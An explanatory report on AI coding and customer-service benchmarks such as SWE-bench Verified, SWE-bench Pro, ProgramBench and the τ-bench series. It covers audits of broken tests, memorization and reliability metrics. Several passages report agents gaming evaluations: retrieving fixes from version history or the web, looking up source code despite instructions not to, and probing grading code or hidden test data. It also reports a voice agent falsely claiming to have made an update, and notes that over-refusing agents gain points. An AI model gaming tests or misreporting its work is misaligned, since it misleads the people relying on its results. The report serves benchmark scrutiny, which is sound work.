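Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, not other people's, so some tests rejected good solutions. Some issues were also too vague to solve. In 2024, OpenAI paid software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, assigning three to each task, and worked with the SWE-bench team to release the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives GPT-4o's score as 33.2%. Over the next year and a half, AI companies routinely quoted their Verified scores when they launched models.

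In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail of the original fix that a solver had no reason to copy. For example, one task was to improve how the code checker pylint handles type hints. Its tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task did not describe. For example, one task described only one of the three issues that the original pull request had fixed in the mathematics library SymPy.

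The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and tasks with broken tests are more likely to be in that group. Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. Yet Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested*, a trade brief from June 2026, lists a Verified score of 95% from the independent tester Vals AI. A model with that score on all 500 tasks must have passed at least 57 of the 82. The strongest models may be good at guessing what a project's programmers would have done, and they may also have already known the answers.

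### Did the models know the answers?

SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, so they can easily end up in training data. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested whether this affected results by comparing tasks from before that year with newer ones. They reasoned that a model that had memorized later versions of a project would do better on the older tasks. Claude 2, given the right files, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Most other models also showed little difference, although GPT-4 fell from 1.96% to zero on a smaller sample. They concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing newer code. Yang and colleagues likewise found no link between SWE-agent's success and the age of an issue.

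The comparison was reasonable but weak. Models that solve 5% of tasks can't be benefiting much from memory, but they also solve too few for a modest effect to show up. The comparison also provides little evidence about models trained years later, when every task was old and people had discussed the benchmark widely online.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns on each Verified task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition added by one Django patch after seeing a snippet of the issue. Claude quoted a comment from a gold patch word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the problem and the corrected line of code. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible.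 In one of these, it correctly suggested in its reasoning that a parameter required by the tests, but not by the issue, might have been added around Django 4.1.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how much that exposure raised their scores, since a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may still solve the task without relying on its memory of the fix.

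Ofir Press, a co-author of both SWE-bench and SWE-agent, rejects the idea that public data invalidates these benchmarks. In a post on X, Press (2026) argued that models don't simply memorize the answers, because scores start near 0%. This argument holds up well for the first models tested, since the fixes were already public in 2023 and Claude 2 still failed almost everything. It is weaker against OpenAI's evidence, which concerns later models.

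An agent can also look up the answer while it works. A GitHub project includes its full history, so the agent's copy may contain the fix unless the testers delete everything after the issue date. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS found agents retrieving fixes with ordinary version-control commands or downloading the repaired code. Jain, at the coding-tools company Cursor, found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of its successful runs on that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access. Careful testers now take both precautions, but a published score may come from a test that lacked them.

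### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI modeled Pro on SWE-bench, with longer tasks in four programming languages. The top score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Anthropic reported the 80.3% score for Claude Fable 5, which it ran in its own software.

OpenAI then audited Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers reviewed separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, judged 200 of them broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Many of the broken tasks had the same faults as those in Verified. Others had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, so flaws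 in Pro can raise a score as well as lower it.

Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about coding benchmarks, complains that OpenAI published its findings from both audits without saying which tasks were broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include a record of its audits and a second score on the cleaner tasks. This would be an easy improvement. With OpenAI's labels, anyone could rescore old results and find out how much the broken tasks had affected the scores.

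Despite these problems, at least some of the rise from 1.96% reflects real improvement. Memorized or looked-up solutions can't easily explain how models solve several hundred different tasks in a plain shell, and the same models write a lot of working software outside benchmarks. But a difference of a few points between two leading models on Verified or Pro now means very little.

### ProgramBench and other successors

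Yang, Press and their collaborators have since moved toward larger tasks. Jimenez and colleagues list two such projects alongside SWE-bench on the team's GitHub page: SWE-smith, a toolkit that generates training data for software agents, and CodeClash, which gives agents a goal instead of a specified task.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild entire programs. Most of the researchers were at Meta, and Narasimhan was not a coauthor. The agent gets a working program and its user documentation, but no source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. Agents may use any programming language and organize the code however they like.

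The design avoids SWE-bench's worst problem, which is that tests can require a function name that nobody mentioned. The hidden tests check only what a program visibly does, such as the text it prints, and the agent can run the original program to find out what that should be. The agents work without internet access to prevent cheating. When Yang and colleagues allowed access but told the models not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for three of the four models, mostly for looking up the source code.

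Memorized code could still help the agents, since these programs' source code has been public for years. To test this, the researchers required agents to write each program in a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 percentage points. The result is hard to interpret because the rule also pushed many agents toward Python, which may suit some models better.

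At launch, none of the nine models tested fully reproduced a single program. Doing so required passing every test, with a median of 770 tests per program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Press's argument about low initial scores is more convincing here than for SWE-bench, because models that had almost certainly seen SQLite's code still couldn't rebuild it. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

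## τ-bench and the reliability of agents that serve customers

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench in 2024 to test how agents deal with customers, who give information piece by piece, change their minds and ask for things the company doesn't allow. A language model plays the customer. In SWE-bench, by contrast, the agent gets its whole task at the start and never has to talk to anyone.

### How τ-bench works

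The benchmark has two settings, an online shop and an airline. In each, the agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and a written policy it must obey. Under the shop's policy, the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. It may cancel only pending orders, and only for one of two accepted reasons. Before making any change, it must list the details and get the customer's explicit yes.

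The simulated customer has instructions that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he will cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card; otherwise he keeps everything.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state, which the researchers worked out in advance. In some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. Suppose Hernandez paid by credit card. Under the policy, refunds for canceled orders go back to the original payment method, so he should decline, and the database should end unchanged.

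GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half the tasks overall and about 35% of the airline tasks. Its chance of completing the same retail task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. To estimate either one, a tester runs a task n times, counts the successes c, and considers every possible way of picking k of the n trials. Pass@k is the share of picks with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with nothing but successes:

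$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Take an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, with k = 4. Only two trials failed, so any four must include a success, and the estimated pass@4 is 100%. There are 70 ways to choose four trials from eight, and 15 ways to choose four from the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. (Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, but with so few trials that shortcut gives too high an answer on average.)

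Pass@k makes sense when there is a way to pick out a successful attempt, such as a test suite for code. A customer gets only one attempt, so if the agent cancels the wrong flight, it doesn't help the customer that the agent would have canceled the right one on another try. A company that handles thousands of similar requests will eventually run into the failed attempts.

Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always completes half the tasks and always fails the other half has a success rate of 50% and a pass^8 of 50%. An agent that completes each task half the time has the same success rate, but its pass^8 is 0.4%. The first agent is much easier to use because its failures are predictable, so the company can send those tasks to human staff.

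### What auditors found

The Hernandez task points to a weakness in the grading. If the correct outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing also produces it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent did, and 6% of the retail tasks. They also found that in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, an agent could pass by pasting the whole database into the chat, because the grading program only searched the agent's messages for the right text.

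The flaw can also inflate the scores of agents that companies might deploy. A model that refuses too readily will gain points on the impossible requests, and these will offset some of the points it loses by wrongly turning customers away. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the score of a do-nothing agent beside the others, which would take almost no work.

Many individual tasks were also wrong. The airline *Benchmark* page on HAL, Princeton's agent leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys have the wrong passenger details, and others require cancellations that the policy forbids. Princeton now offers the other 26 tasks as a separate, cleaner test, though each one is worth almost four percentage points of the score.

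The simulated customer also makes mistakes. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) first rewrote the customers' instructions in a more structured form and reviewed the tasks by running simulations. People who then checked conversations still found customer errors in 47% of those about airlines and 40% of those about retail. Most were harmless, but in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones, the customer did something that made success impossible, such as contradicting its own goal. Such errors are especially bad for pass^k. If they occur at random in 13% of conversations, even a perfect agent would complete an airline task in all four attempts only about 57% of the time.

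In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, an updated collection with fixes contributed by users. The project's README reports more than 75 fixes, including corrected answer keys and clearer instructions, and credits an analysis by four Amazon researchers. These fixes change individual tasks, so they don't remove the do-nothing problem, which comes from the grading rule.

Amazon's *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated actions that change the environment from those that only look something up. Each additional mistake in an action that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower a 75% chance of success to about 19%. An agent can repeat a bad search but often can't undo a cancellation, which is a good reason to put extra checks on the few steps that change something.

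Sierra sells customer-service agents, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure them. It says its experience building and deploying agents shaped the newer tests. That probably makes the tasks more realistic, but it also lets a vendor decide which abilities the tests measure. Publishing the code and tasks is a partial safeguard, since it allowed outsiders to find the errors described above.

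### When the customer also has to act

In the original τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. Technical support often works differently because the customer is holding the broken phone. τ²-bench adds a telecom company whose simulated customers have 30 tools of their own for checking and changing a simulated phone.

In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service". The agent asks him to check the phone's status, and he finds that airplane mode is on. He turns airplane mode off, but there is still no signal. The agent then has him check the SIM card. The phone doesn't recognize it, so the agent asks him to take it out and put it back. The signal returns, and the program passes the agent because the phone is connected.

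Barres and colleagues generated these tasks by combining small faults, each with a known solution and a test of whether the solution had worked. This gave 2,285 combinations, from which they chose 114. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of them, compared with 74% of retail and 56% of airline tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the most, 49%.

To measure how much of the difficulty came from dealing with a customer, the researchers gave the agent a written summary of the problem and direct control of the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points, and that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose by 25. Guiding another person was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-4.1 still failed nearly half the tasks when it worked alone. With a customer involved, both models' success rates approached zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

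Agents also tended to do better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a retired librarian who was easily flustered and worried about losing photos. Oddly, they did no better with customers who had no described personality than with the librarian.

Newer models do much better on this test. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completes 90% of the telecom tasks, 83% of the airline tasks and 81% of the retail tasks. If the simulated customers still spoil about one airline or retail conversation in eight, the airline and retail scores are close to the maximum. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page, part of a database of AI tests, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Sierra's researchers have responded by making the job harder.

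### Voice calls

τ-Voice uses the same retail, airline and telecom tasks, but the customer speaks. Ray and colleagues tested voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. The software exchanges audio in slices of 200 milliseconds, so either side can interrupt. In the clean condition, callers have American accents and a quiet line. The realistic condition adds other accents, background noise, dropped audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room. These are the success rates, in percent:

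| | Retail | Airline | Telecom | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI voice, clean | 48 | 46 | 58 | 51 |
| xAI voice, realistic | 39 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| OpenAI voice, clean | 71 | 48 | 28 | 49 |
| OpenAI voice, realistic | 45 | 40 | 21 | 35 |
| Google voice, clean | 45 | 28 | 20 | 31 |
| Google voice, realistic | 30 | 30 | 18 | 26 |

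Most of the gap between voice agents and GPT-5 appears even with clean audio. GPT-5 can reason silently without a time limit, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or so. When Ray and colleagues examined failed calls, they often found that the agent got stuck at the start because it couldn't get a name or email address right, even when the caller spelled it out. In another call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address but hadn't used any tool to do so.

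Accents alone lowered the score of xAI's model on retail tasks by 18 points and that of Google's by only one. The voices were synthetic, so the results don't reliably predict how real callers would fare, but a company should check how an agent handles accents before putting it on its phone line. xAI's model also interrupted callers on 84% of turns. OpenAI's rarely interrupted, but it treated nearly every "mm-hmm" and cough as something to respond to.

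Victor Barres, a lead author of both τ²-bench and τ-Voice, wrote on a personal news page in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text models in about eight months. The results under clean conditions fit that claim, with xAI's 51% close to GPT-4.1's 54%, but the results under realistic conditions are much lower. All these voice scores are probably out of date. By August, *DuplexWorld* (2026), a newer voice benchmark, described current agents as "far more capable" and in need of newer tests.

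### Finding the rules

In the earlier tests, the whole policy fits in the agent's instructions, but a real company's rules are scattered across hundreds of documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks. A task requires information from about 19 documents on average. The agent can't use some of its tools until it finds the documents that name them.

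Agents that act too soon handle some requests wrongly. A customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the card's rules and recent transactions mean that the agent should cancel it instead. Another customer says that the bank has approved all of their disputes and asks for the money. The bank's system shows a dispute still under review, but many agents paid without checking.

The best result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2 searching the documents with shell commands. The best pass^4 was 13.4%. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, since Claude Opus 4.5 completed just 39.7% of tasks even when the researchers gave it exactly those documents. Reviewers found that the simulated customer made errors that could ruin a task in only 4 of 194 conversations, so broken simulations can't explain the low scores either.

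With the bank included, τ³-bench has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* listing.

### Agents that build agents

In *τ^τ-bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the series, coding agents build a customer-service agent instead of serving customers themselves. The agent they build then faces simulated customers. Narasimhan is one of the paper's four authors. The coding agent receives material a business might have, including handbooks, chat transcripts, spreadsheets and recorded calls. It can question a simulated client, and it must keep the finished agent's running costs within a budget.

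Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, built the best agents. They scored 23.9% across 53 tasks, while agents built by an expert working with a model scored 82.2%. The expert had helped create the benchmark and knew the correct rules, so 82.2% is a ceiling rather than a typical human result. Banking accounts for 35 of the tasks and so heavily affects the overall score. Claude's agents scored 5.9% on banking and 72.8% on retail, where the expert's scored 84.0%.

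The builders mostly searched the documents for keywords instead of reading them, and they rarely asked the client anything. One searched three times for a memo giving a minimum funding amount, decided the gap was "inherent to the task" and submitted its work. The client would have given the figure, $2,500, if asked. When the client held some of the requirements, builders that asked no questions averaged 16%, and those that asked at least four averaged 50%.

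Because the original airline and retail tasks are public, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues renamed the companies and changed every policy value, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering the old ones. They also found that, depending on the setup, between 17% and 42% of runs included at least one suspected attempt to cheat, such as hunting for the hidden test data or reading the grading code. None succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers out of the builders' environment. A company that asks an agent to build and test a replacement for its human staff may not take that precaution.

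### What the group says about measurement and safety

Narasimhan and his coauthors usually treat safety as a practical matter of what an agent might do to the people and systems around it. In their 2022 ReAct paper, they warned that a language model connected to an outside environment could look up private information or take harmful actions. They limited their own agents to Wikipedia and WebShop, where the agents couldn't edit pages or make real purchases. When they introduced τ-bench two years later, they described interacting with users and following rules as "vital to safe and realistic deployment".

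The τ²-bench paper includes a short broader-impact statement, which describes standard benchmarks as crucial for "ensuring societal control" of AI and says that agents must work safely with people. The statement in τ-Voice is about callers whom a voice agent might serve badly because of their accents, and the one in τ-Knowledge says that no direct harm is expected from the work. None of the three mentions catastrophic risk or regulation.

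Shunyu Yao argued in "The Second Half", an April 2025 essay giving only Yao's own views, that AI researchers had found a general recipe that could beat almost any benchmark, so deciding what to measure would now matter more than inventing new training methods. Yao questioned two habits in benchmark design. Most benchmarks have the agent work without a person involved, which τ-bench was meant to change. They also score each task separately, whereas a human employee gets better at a job over time. τ-bench does this too. Every trial starts afresh, so pass^k measures how consistent an agent is, but not whether it learns from its mistakes.

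Some of Narasimhan's safety research concerns what models say. His homepage lists a 2023 paper on toxicity in ChatGPT among his research highlights. He was also one of three equal advisers on *Probing AI Safety with Source Code* (2025), in which Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as simple code. For example, an instruction to make a statement more toxic became a call to a function named "make_more_toxic", with the statement as its input. The meaning is the same, so a model that refuses the ordinary version should refuse the code too. The researchers concluded that current models fall "concerningly short" of being safe.

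His project with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, is closer to the work on agents. It will develop tests of how reliable and consistent software engineering agents are, with a focus on what Schmidt Sciences calls "potential catastrophic failures". This probably means something like wiping a company's database, not a threat to humanity. Schmidt Sciences compares the approach to ToolEmu, a system in which a language model imitates tools so that researchers can watch an agent make dangerous mistakes without real damage. The new tests would fill a gap, because SWE-bench grades only the final patch and would still pass an agent that deleted someone's files while producing a correct fix.
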